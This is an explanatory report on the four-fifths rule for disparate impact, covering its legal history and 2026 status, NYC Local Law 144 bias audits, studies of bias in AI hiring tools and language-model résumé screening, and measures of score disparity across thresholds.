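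Even there, judges have declined to make the rule the test for disparate impact. In a footnote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court's plurality noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it had served courts only as a rule of thumb. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in 2010 that the rule had "not been particularly persuasive", at least as a requirement for plaintiffs. Raghavan and Kim, who collect these decisions, conclude that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient to show disparate impact.

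Plaintiffs have made an initial showing of disparate impact with ratios above 0.8. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, which the First Circuit decided in 2014, the city's police department had tested officers' hair for drugs. Nearly everyone passed, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1, but Black officers tested positive more often than white officers, and enough officers were tested to make chance an unlikely explanation. The court called the four-fifths rule a "helpful benchmark" in some circumstances but refused to treat it as generally decisive.

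A low ratio is not sufficient evidence of adverse impact because it may depend on the outcomes of a few people. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the second had 10. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group. Several appeals courts have found low ratios unconvincing for this reason.

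Judges rely mainly on significance tests, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test. Some also ask whether the gap is big enough to matter in practice, and they use the four-fifths ratio as one of several measures of that. Statistical significance isn't enough to show that a gap matters in practice, because with enough applicants even a tiny gap is significant.

### Why the agencies avoided a significance test

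The officials who wrote the Guidelines chose not to rely mainly on significance tests. They explained in the 1979 questions and answers that when an employer selects few people, a test at the usual 0.05 level will often miss even a large real difference. They wanted a practical measure of whether a difference was substantial, one that an employer could apply without a statistician.

This argument is strong for small employers. Suppose a firm has 30 applicants from each of two groups, and its procedure passes 50% of one group and 30% of the other in the long run. The true impact ratio is 0.6, but a significance test would detect this gap only a little more than one time in three. If officials investigated only significant results, small firms could use badly skewed procedures for years without being investigated, while a large firm would face questions about a gap of one or two percentage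 points. Under a ratio threshold, both firms face the same standard, but there are many false alarms when groups are small.

Whether such a crude rule is acceptable depends on what happens when a test fails it. If an official then asks for more data, a crude rule that everyone understands and can calculate in a minute has advantages over a better one that employers can dispute. Under the Guidelines, failing the rule triggered a validity study. Raghavan and Kim describe validation as technically complex and costly, and the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a study relating scores to job performance. Employers therefore had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.8 by any available means, including ones that did nothing to improve the test.

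Critics with opposite aims object to that incentive. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to balance the numbers. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had broken the law because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise be liable. Raghavan and Kim, who want better tools for detecting discrimination, worry that employers and vendors will game the measure. Both objections are less serious when an investigator computes the ratio from an employer's past decisions than when the employer or its software vendor aims for a particular ratio beforehand.

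### From enforcement to software

Machine-learning researchers adopted the number as a target of that second kind. In an influential early example, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) defined a data set as having disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the other group's rate. This definition lets anyone calculate from a table what had been a legal conclusion, reached by a court after hearing the employer's defence.

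The definition let them ask a mathematical question: can someone certify, before training any model, that no model built on the data will cross the line? Suppose that a model selects a share *β* of the disadvantaged group and a share *α* of the other group. Someone who sees only the model's decisions could try to guess each person's group, by guessing that everyone selected belongs to the favoured group and everyone rejected to the disadvantaged one. The guess is wrong for a share *β* of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − *α* of the favoured group, so the average error over the two groups is

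(*β* + 1 − *α*)/2

If the model violates the four-fifths rule, *β* is at most 0.8*α*, so *α* is at least 1.25*β*. The average error is then at most 1/2 − *β*/8. The certificate follows from this bound. If no method can guess people's groups from the data with an average error that low, no model trained on the data can select the disadvantaged group at rate *β* and violate the rule.

The certificate is hard to obtain. In the résumé example, category D's selection rate is 32%, so the bound is 50% − 4% = 46%, while random guessing has an error rate of 50%. The company could rule out a violation only if its data were almost useless for predicting whether an applicant belonged to category A or category D. If it selected only 1.6% of category D, the bound would rise to 49.8%. When the data do reveal people's groups, Feldman and colleagues proposed altering the other attributes until the groups'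 distributions match, while keeping each person's rank within their group.

The same mathematics would give a similar bound for any other ratio, but software developers also adopted 0.8 and applied it to measures that the Guidelines never mention. Aequitas, a bias-audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, and dalex, a Python package for examining models, both pass ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 by default. They apply these limits to several measures besides the selection rate, including the false positive rate, which is the share of actual negatives that a model wrongly marks as positive.

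No employment agency proposed such a limit. A committee chose the four-fifths cut-off for hiring rates, and it has no special meaning for accuracy or false positive rates, where it gives strange results. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 95% of one group and 78% of another. The ratio of the accuracies is 0.82, which is within the limit, although the model makes errors more than four times as often for the second group. False positive rates of 0.2% and 0.3% have a ratio of 0.67, which is outside the limit, although the difference affects one person in a thousand.

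In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue against this borrowing. They criticize the field for treating one part of a legal procedure as the whole and for building that mistake into popular toolkits. Under the law, a ratio below 0.8 opens an inquiry in which the employer can defend itself, and a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out an inquiry. Toolkits use the same ratio to decide whether a model is fair.

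Raghavan and Kim add that developers who aim for 0.8 to comply with US law are mistaken, since the law does not define discrimination that way. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on algorithms in hiring, likewise describes the ratio as a rule of thumb that is not always appropriate and does not replace a test of statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim also argue that a developer has less excuse than a court for relying on a ratio of selection rates. A court reviews past decisions and often lacks the information for a more refined analysis. A developer can test a model in other ways while building it, and regulators could require this.

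Despite these criticisms, the ratio is still useful as a trigger for closer examination. An evaluator with hundreds of models and little time needs some way to decide what to examine first, and a shared cut-off stops developers from choosing a lenient one after seeing the results. But these reasons don't justify concluding that a model with a ratio of 0.81 is fair, or using the same cut-off for false positives as for job offers.

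### The rule's legal status at the end of 2026

The federal government is now withdrawing the Guidelines. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

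The EEOC's chair also asked the Justice Department whether the commission's long-standing interpretations were constitutional, and the Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June 2026 that they were not. Its lawyers accept that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination, but they object to liability for effects alone and to requiring employers to validate practices that have adverse impact. They presume that employment practices are related to the job, and they would allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary ones. If judges agreed, a low impact ratio would matter much less, because almost any employer could meet the second step of the case. The opinion does not have the force of law, and the law firm Crowell advises employers that they can still face disparate-impact claims.

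The four agencies that adopted the Guidelines, or their successors, have moved at different speeds:

| Agency | Action in 2026 | Status on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, successor to the Civil Service Commission | Removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules | In effect since 31 July |
| Department of Labor | Removed its own copy of the Guidelines | In effect since 26 October |
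| EEOC | Sent a rescission to the White House on 16 October | Under review |
| Department of Justice | Sent a rescission to the White House on 16 October | Under review |

The personnel office's change is an interim rule, and the office was to take comments for 60 days before deciding whether to keep it (OPM, 2026). NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) gives the date it took effect. The Labor Department's change comes from OFCCP, the office that oversees federal contractors. Its *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) deletes the Guidelines only from the rules for those contractors and leaves other agencies' versions in place.

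The EEOC's version is therefore the one that matters most to private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the rescission of that version as a final rule. The commission planned to issue the rule in November 2026, without first inviting public comment, and put it into effect in January 2027. It did not issue the rule in November, and the White House's public list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, still showed the EEOC and Justice Department rescissions as pending on 4 December. A separate EEOC plan would end the duty to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnic group, but the commission has listed it only as a proposal, which must go through public comment.

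If the EEOC's rescission takes effect, its rules will no longer include the four-fifths sentence or the official account of how an employer can validate a test. Title VII itself will not change, according to National Law Review. Congress wrote the three-step procedure into the statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it. Judges who never treated the ratio as binding will have no less reason to look at selection rates than before, but it is unclear how much they will keep consulting the Guidelines' standards for validation.

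Some state and local governments require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate-impact standards. New York City's audit law, Local Law 144, requires employers to disclose impact ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 complies as fully as one that publishes 0.95.

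## What have audits of hiring tools found when the statistic was changed?

New York City has changed the statistic in a hiring rule once, and researchers have since checked what difference the change made. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, requires yearly bias audits by auditors independent of both the employer and the tool's vendor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on 5 July 2023.

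### From the mean to the median

In September 2022, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published a first draft of its rule that required auditors to divide each group's mean score by the highest mean of any group. After employers, software vendors and advocacy groups commented, the department switched to the median in its second draft that December and kept the change in the final rule. For tools that pass or reject people, auditors calculate impact ratios from each category's selection rate. For tools that give scores, they use the scoring rate, which is the share of people in the category who score above the overall median. If a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, auditors calculate a rate for each type.

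The median causes problems when a tool uses few distinct scores. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 applicants from 1 to 5, giving 200 a 5, 350 a 4 and the rest a 3 or less. The median is 4 and only the 200 people with a 5 are above it, so the scoring rate uses a cut-off that 20% of applicants pass instead of half.

Auditors must cover 14 intersectional categories, formed by combining two sexes with seven racial or ethnic categories. They leave out people whose sex or race is unknown but must report how many there were.

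The final rule also lets an auditor omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the department's worked example of a selection tool with 2,571 applicants, only one of the 14 cells has an impact ratio below 0.8. That cell contains 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Since these women are 0.7% of the applicants, an auditor could omit their ratio.

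Omitting a ratio based on 17 people is reasonable, but a percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small. In the department's example of a scoring tool with 168 applicants, a cell of 4 people is 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include it. A large employer has the opposite problem. In a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page for the rule, the New York hospital group NYU Langone Health reported receiving 368,536 applications in one year. If one audit covered all of them, the auditor could omit a category with 7,000 applications, although that is enough to estimate its selection rate to within about one percentage point.

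### Enforcement so far

Employers publish their audits on their own websites, and there seems to be no public register. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Those covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools meet these conditions.

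In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked companies. State auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has committed to most of the recommendations.

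Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so they could keep using the same tools.

### Ten models and one real cut-off

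Researchers can check whether the median gives the right answer only if they know the threshold an employer actually used. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) examined a recruitment company that had trained ten machine-learning models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used a threshold of 50. The paper analysed the scores of 77,460 candidates, leaving out those whose gender or ethnicity was missing from the company's data.

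They calculated each group's impact ratio at the median and at 50, for both attributes and all ten models, which makes 20 comparisons. They expected the two thresholds to give similar results, because the median is 50 if scores are spread symmetrically around the middle of the scale. In 16 comparisons the same groups fell below 0.8 at both thresholds. In the other four, all about ethnicity, one group was below 0.8 at one threshold and above it at the other:

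| Model | Group | Ratio of means | Impact ratio at the median | Impact ratio at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.90 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

Model 3 is the clearest case. An audit would have reported a ratio of 0.89 for candidates of two or more ethnicities under the city's first draft and 0.85 under the final rule. At the company's real threshold, these candidates passed at 0.75 times the rate of Asian candidates, who had the highest rate. Model 5 shows a similar pattern. In model 2, the median exaggerates the disparity instead. The two ratios for model 1 hardly disagree, since they are almost equal and happen to lie on either side of 0.8.

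The ratio of means is above 0.8 in all four rows. For Black candidates, model 3 gives a ratio of 0.84 by means, but 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at 50, so the ratio of means does not show a disparity that appears at both thresholds. The city therefore improved its rule by dropping the mean, but the median can still be far from the threshold used to select candidates.

Filippi and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.75 could be sampling error. The ten models come from one company, so the four disagreements are not independent. The researchers all worked at Holistic AI, an auditing firm with a commercial interest in what the law requires auditors to measure. The choice of threshold still changed which groups fell below 0.8, but these limitations make "four in twenty" weak evidence of how often that happens elsewhere.

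### Two measures for the whole range of scores

As a remedy, they propose two measures that do not depend on a single threshold. Both start by rejecting the lowest-scoring share *p* of all candidates and calculating each group's impact ratio among those who remain. Call that ratio BinDI(*p*). At *p* = 0.5 it is the city's median-based ratio. Repeating the calculation for every *p* from 0 to 1 gives a curve, which the two measures summarise as follows:

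AucDI = ∫₀¹ BinDI(*p*) π(*p*) d*p*

PfDI = ∫₀¹ **1**[BinDI(*p*) ≥ 0.8] π(*p*) d*p*

AucDI is the average height of the curve. In PfDI, the bracket equals 1 if the impact ratio is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the result is the share of rejection rates at which the group meets that threshold. The weight π(*p*) reflects how likely the employer is to reject that share of candidates. The researchers use equal weights throughout. For both measures, they treat a value below 0.8 as a warning, but acknowledge that there is no perfect way to choose that limit.

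For women in the résumé example, AucDI is about 0.87 and PfDI is about 0.80. The PfDI value means women's impact ratio stays at 0.8 or above as long as the company rejects no more than about 80% of applicants.

The two measures do detect disparities that the mean and median miss in theoretical examples, such as two groups with the same average but different spreads. They do less well on the four real disagreements:

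| Model | Group | Impact ratio at 50 | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

AucDI does not flag models 3 and 5, where the real ratio was below 0.8. PfDI flags all four rows, including model 2, where the real ratio was 0.91. Both measures count thresholds that the company never used, so neither reliably reproduces what happened to its candidates. Filippi and colleagues recommend analysing pass rates when the threshold is known. Their measures are more useful to a vendor that sells one scoring tool to many employers with different thresholds, especially if the vendor knows roughly how selective its customers are and weights the curve accordingly.

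### Yes-or-no answers from language models

Employers can also screen candidates by giving a general-purpose language model a résumé and asking for a judgement. The largest of the 2026 audits asked only for "yes" or "no". Gao and colleagues made four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, giving the 24,024 pairs already described. In a second experiment, they compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs for 13 of the 14 models.

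GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Among the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. Their published figures also allow a comparison of impact ratios, as in these four results:

| Model and comparison | "Yes" answers | Gap and 95% interval, in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 91% | 2.12 for white names (1.82 to 2.43) | 0.98 |
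| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 42% | 3.01 for Black names (2.51 to 3.50) | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 78% | 0.14 for Black names (−0.21 to 0.48) | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 25% | 5.80 for female names (5.48 to 6.12) | 0.79 |

Across the 27 combinations of model and attribute, 21 of the intervals exclude zero, but only one impact ratio is below four-fifths, for male names under Claude 3 Haiku. An auditor using significance tests would therefore report a disparity in most of these models, while the four-fifths rule would flag only Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3.5-turbo's impact ratio is close to 1 because the model answered "yes" for nine profiles in ten, even though it rejected Black names about 1.27 times as often as white ones.

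### When the score changes and the decision does not

Gao and colleagues collected no scores, so their audit can't show whether a model's scores and decisions agree. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) collected both in *Can AI Judge You?*. They wrote job descriptions for 14 roles in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and, for each role, a baseline résumé that met every requirement. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models evaluated each of the 210 résumés 20 times. In separate runs, the models gave either a score from 0 to 100 or a decision to shortlist or reject.

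For each model, the researchers looked for the score threshold that best reproduced the model's own shortlist decisions. They measured the match by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of shortlisted résumés above the threshold and the share of rejected résumés below it. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Model | Best-matching threshold | Balanced accuracy | Jobs where scores fell after losing three requirements | Jobs where shortlisting fell |
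|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Scores and decisions agree closely for Nemotron and MiniMax and much less well for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Even where they agree, a large change in the score can leave the decision unchanged. MiniMax's average score for the software engineer's résumé was 72.0. It fell to 59.5 without three required skills and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. An employer using a score threshold of 70 would have rejected the weakest version.

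Whether an auditor uses scores or decisions also affects what they can detect. Roy and colleagues tested whether the three required qualifications for a job carried equal weight. They found unequal weights in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model using the scores, but in only 15 using the decisions. A yes-or-no decision contains less information than a score, so the lower count doesn't mean that the decisions weighed the qualifications more evenly.

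Their name tests used scores, and they found no significant effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects. In a separate test of first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups, they found 29 significant differences between combinations of group and gender, all in Nemotron. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. Both scores are well above 56, the threshold that best matches Nemotron's decisions, so the gap would probably not change who is shortlisted. It could matter if an employer interviewed the highest scorers first. The researchers give no confidence intervals for the name effects.

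### Ratings, rankings and order

Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench, a 2026 test of how models distribute charitable aid, suggested that the question format could reverse the direction of a bias. Models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

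They sent 40,726 requests to five models. Two were open-weight, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. Only names signalled race and gender. For hiring, the differences between Black and white names were:

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
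|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking, 150 sets of four | +0.022 positions | −0.090 to +0.134 |
| Ranking, 750 sets of four | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The reversal did not appear. The ratings slightly favoured Black names, the decisions showed no clear difference, and none of the 36 planned comparisons across the three fields remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ratings and decisions therefore agree in showing no sizeable gap.

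The last two rows show the effect of adding data. With 150 sets, the interval was too wide to exclude the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study, 0.067 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets, which cut the interval to less than half its width, about as expected from a fivefold increase in data. A formal test then ruled out a difference of 0.067 positions. They disclose that they added the data after seeing the first estimate. The result covers only hiring, because the rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to exclude a penalty that large. The interval also depended on the statistical method, as a different regression on the original 150 sets gave a much wider one, from −0.15 to +0.20.

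Position in the list had a clearer effect than race. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. But the interval for the difference between those two effects includes zero, so the paper's title overstates the evidence that the audit's design matters more than demographics. Roy and colleagues found the opposite order effect. Their four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. Auditors who do not rotate the order could mistake either effect for a preference between groups.

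Vohra and Ravikiran also describe an error in one of their own checks. When they reworded the rating instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. But their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. When they compared the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by only −0.01 points.

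An audit's conclusion can also depend on which task it gives the model. Keita and colleagues collected salary estimates and a list of ten suitable jobs for each version of a résumé. The salary estimates favoured the male versions, but the job lists showed only a slight tilt towards managerial jobs for men, so an auditor who looked only at the lists would have found little disparity.

### From test conditions to deployed tools

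The 2026 audits show how particular models respond to particular prompts. The only details of a job posting that Gao and colleagues gave the model were the employer, job title, location and date, whereas a commercial product may add a full job description, its own instructions and a recruiter's review. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly switched off the models' reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model can do before it answers. When they switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009 (interval −0.071 to 0.088). A vendor that changes a setting or replaces its model could therefore make an earlier audit out of date.

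Filippi and colleagues' data are closer to real use, but they come from one unnamed company. The audits published under Local Law 144 cover many more employers, and most of their impact ratios look reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 reports in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. They argue that such figures are incomplete because many audits lack demographic data, combine data in unclear ways or use measures that don't match how employers use the tools.

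Missing data could easily change a result. In the résumé example, women's impact ratio is 0.85. If 63 more women had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected all of them, the true ratio would be just below 0.8, but the audit would still report 0.85. This case is extreme, but the published figures can't rule it out. Combining employers can also hide a disparity. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and select half the men. If one selects 350 women and the other 550, the combined ratio is 0.90, although the first employer's ratio is 0.70.

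Lawsuits may test some deployed tools more directly. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost all Fortune 500 companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York's audits would not help with the claim about older workers, because the rule does not require auditors to compare age groups.

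## Can one number describe the gap at every threshold?

A vendor may sell one scoring tool to employers with different thresholds, and an employer may move its own threshold when it has more vacancies. An auditor who doesn't know which threshold an employer will use might want one measure of disparity that covers every threshold. Researchers have proposed several, and each can miss a gap that matters to someone.

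### When no threshold shows a gap

Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, define a system as threshold-invariantly fair if it meets a fairness condition, such as equal pass rates, at every threshold. Pass rates can be equal at every threshold only if the two groups have identical score distributions. If both groups pass at the same rate at 60 and at 61, the same share of each must score between 60 and 61, and the same holds for any other pair of thresholds. Jiang and colleagues call equal pass rates at every threshold strong demographic parity.

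Chen and Wu also derive a limit on the pass-rate gap between groups whose score distributions are nearly equal. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the groups' density curves (smoothed histograms) never differ in height by more than *ε*, the gap at threshold *t* is at most *ε* times the smaller of *t* and 1 − *t*. This guarantee is weak for the narrow and wide groups described earlier, which both average 50 but have standard deviations of 8 and 12. Their *ε* is 1.66 after rescaling, so the bound allows a gap of 66 percentage points at a threshold of 0.6, where the real gap is 9.6.

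Identical distributions are not enough to make a tool good, since scoring applicants at random would also produce them. A second version of the condition requires equal distributions only among people with the same true outcome, such as all those who would do the job well. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, warn that even this version often ruins a model's ability to rank people. Most useful tools will therefore have a gap at some thresholds, and the problem is to measure it.

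### Five measures

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of a group that scores at or below *t*, and *f*(*t*) the height of its density curve. The main candidates are:

- the standardised mean difference *d*, already introduced;
- the probability of outscoring, which is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, and is 50% if neither has the advantage;
- the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, max |*F*₁(*t*) − *F*₂(*t*)|, which is the largest pass-rate gap at any threshold;
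- the area between the cumulative curves (ABCC), ∫₀¹ |*F*₁(*t*) − *F*₂(*t*)| d*t*, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance described earlier, the average absolute pass-rate gap over all thresholds;
- the area between the density curves (ABPC), ∫₀¹ |*f*₁(*t*) − *f*₂(*t*)| d*t*, which runs from 0 for identical groups to 2 for groups with no scores in common.

If the invented scores follow bell curves, the results are:

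| Measure | Men and women | Narrow and wide groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate gap at 60 | 6.0 points | 9.6 points |
| *d* | 0.16 | 0 |
| Probability of outscoring | 54.5% | 50% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 6.4 points | 9.7 points |
| ABCC | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| ABPC | 0.13 | 0.39 |

By *d* and the probability of outscoring, only men and women differ. By the other three, the narrow and wide groups differ more.

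Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced ABCC and ABPC in *Retiring ΔDP* and set two criteria for a good measure. Sufficiency means that the measure is zero if and only if the distributions are identical. Fidelity means that it doesn't change when a developer rescales the scores without changing anyone's order. Differences in means and in pass rates at one threshold both fail sufficiency. In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from US survey data and penalised it for any gap between men's and women's average predictions. The penalty cut that gap from 6.7 points to 0.4, but ABCC fell only from 0.071 to 0.033, because the two distributions still had different shapes.

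Han and colleagues prove that ABPC meets both criteria, but they prove only sufficiency for ABCC, which fails on fidelity. If the developer replaces every score in the narrow and wide groups with ten times its square root, ABCC falls from 0.032 to about 0.023, although nobody's rank changes. The older Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance meets both criteria and, unlike ABPC, doesn't require estimating a density curve.

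Meeting both criteria has a drawback, though. Suppose every man scored between 60 and 61 and every woman between 59 and 60. ABPC would be 2 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance 100 points, the largest possible values, while ABCC would be 0.01. The large values are right for a company with a threshold of 60, since every man passes and no woman does, but 0.01 is the better description for a company that pays a bonus in proportion to the score.

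### From toxicity classifiers to medical scans

Measures of ranking became common in fairness work through models that score online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or abuse. An early model behind the Perspective API, a comment-scoring service, gave high scores to harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) wanted to measure this bias without choosing a threshold. They started from the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC is therefore a probability of outscoring that compares outcomes instead of groups.

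Subgroup AUC is the AUC among comments that mention one identity. On sentences built from templates, the early model's subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, so it separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly within that group. But it scored the group's harmless sentences far too high. Borkan and colleagues found this with BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC, which compares harmless comments from the subgroup with toxic comments from the rest of the data. It was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later model's BPSN AUC was 0.91.

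They also simulated a subgroup with the same mean score as everyone else but a wider spread, much like the narrow and wide groups. None of their measures detected the difference, and they advised anyone who cares about such cases to use a more sensitive measure.

Kallus and Zhou's *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* independently proposed a similar measure, the xAUC disparity, which compares how often group A's positives outrank group B's negatives with how often group B's positives outrank group A's negatives. Vogel and colleagues later showed that making two such AUCs equal guarantees equal error rates only at some threshold that isn't known in advance. In their lending example, creditworthy people in both groups are equally likely to outscore a bad borrower. At a strict threshold of 0.85, the lender still rejects 30% of the creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the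 other. The error rates match at 0.72, but at that threshold the lender would accept about a quarter of the bad borrowers.

The US Justice Department's PATTERN tool estimates whether federal prisoners will reoffend, which affects how soon they can earn release. According to *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), the department called the tool neutral in a 2020 report because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. The tool's risk categories still had racial disparities, and the department later moved the thresholds partly to reduce them.

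In the résumé example, if the developer subtracted 10 points from every woman's score, the ranking among women would stay the same, and so would their subgroup AUC, but their selection rate would fall from 34% to 14%. AUC also doesn't reflect how common the outcome is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that, at an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct if half the people have the outcome, but only about 10% are correct if 3% have it.

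AUC is still widely used, and some papers defend it, including *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), whose subtitle is "AUC Is Not the Problem". *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the gap between the highest and lowest group AUC as its main fairness measure, because diseases are more common in some groups than others and the measure needs no fixed threshold. That is a sound reason to compare how well a model ranks patients within each group, but equal AUCs don't show that patients in each group are equally likely to get a correct diagnosis.

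In a May 2026 experiment, Surana retrained a toxicity classifier with more weight on rare groups (*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*). BPSN AUC improved for all eight identity groups. The paper also reports, for seven of them, the gap in error rates between the group and other comments at a threshold of 0.5, which widened for four groups and narrowed for three. For comments mentioning white people, BPSN AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88, while the error gap grew from 19.9 to 21.7 points. Some of these changes come from very few comments. The largest increase in the error gap, from 16.7 to 22.8 points for comments mentioning Black people, is about nine comments out of 146.

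### What a single number loses

Averages over all thresholds include thresholds that nobody will use. ABCC gives a threshold of 5 the same weight as one of 60. The average gap between the narrow and wide groups is 3.2 points by this measure, but 8.9 points if employers only use thresholds from 55 to 65. AucDI and PfDI, the two audit measures from the previous section, have the same weakness unless the auditor weights them by likely rejection rates. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the gap at the worst threshold, even if no employer would choose that threshold.

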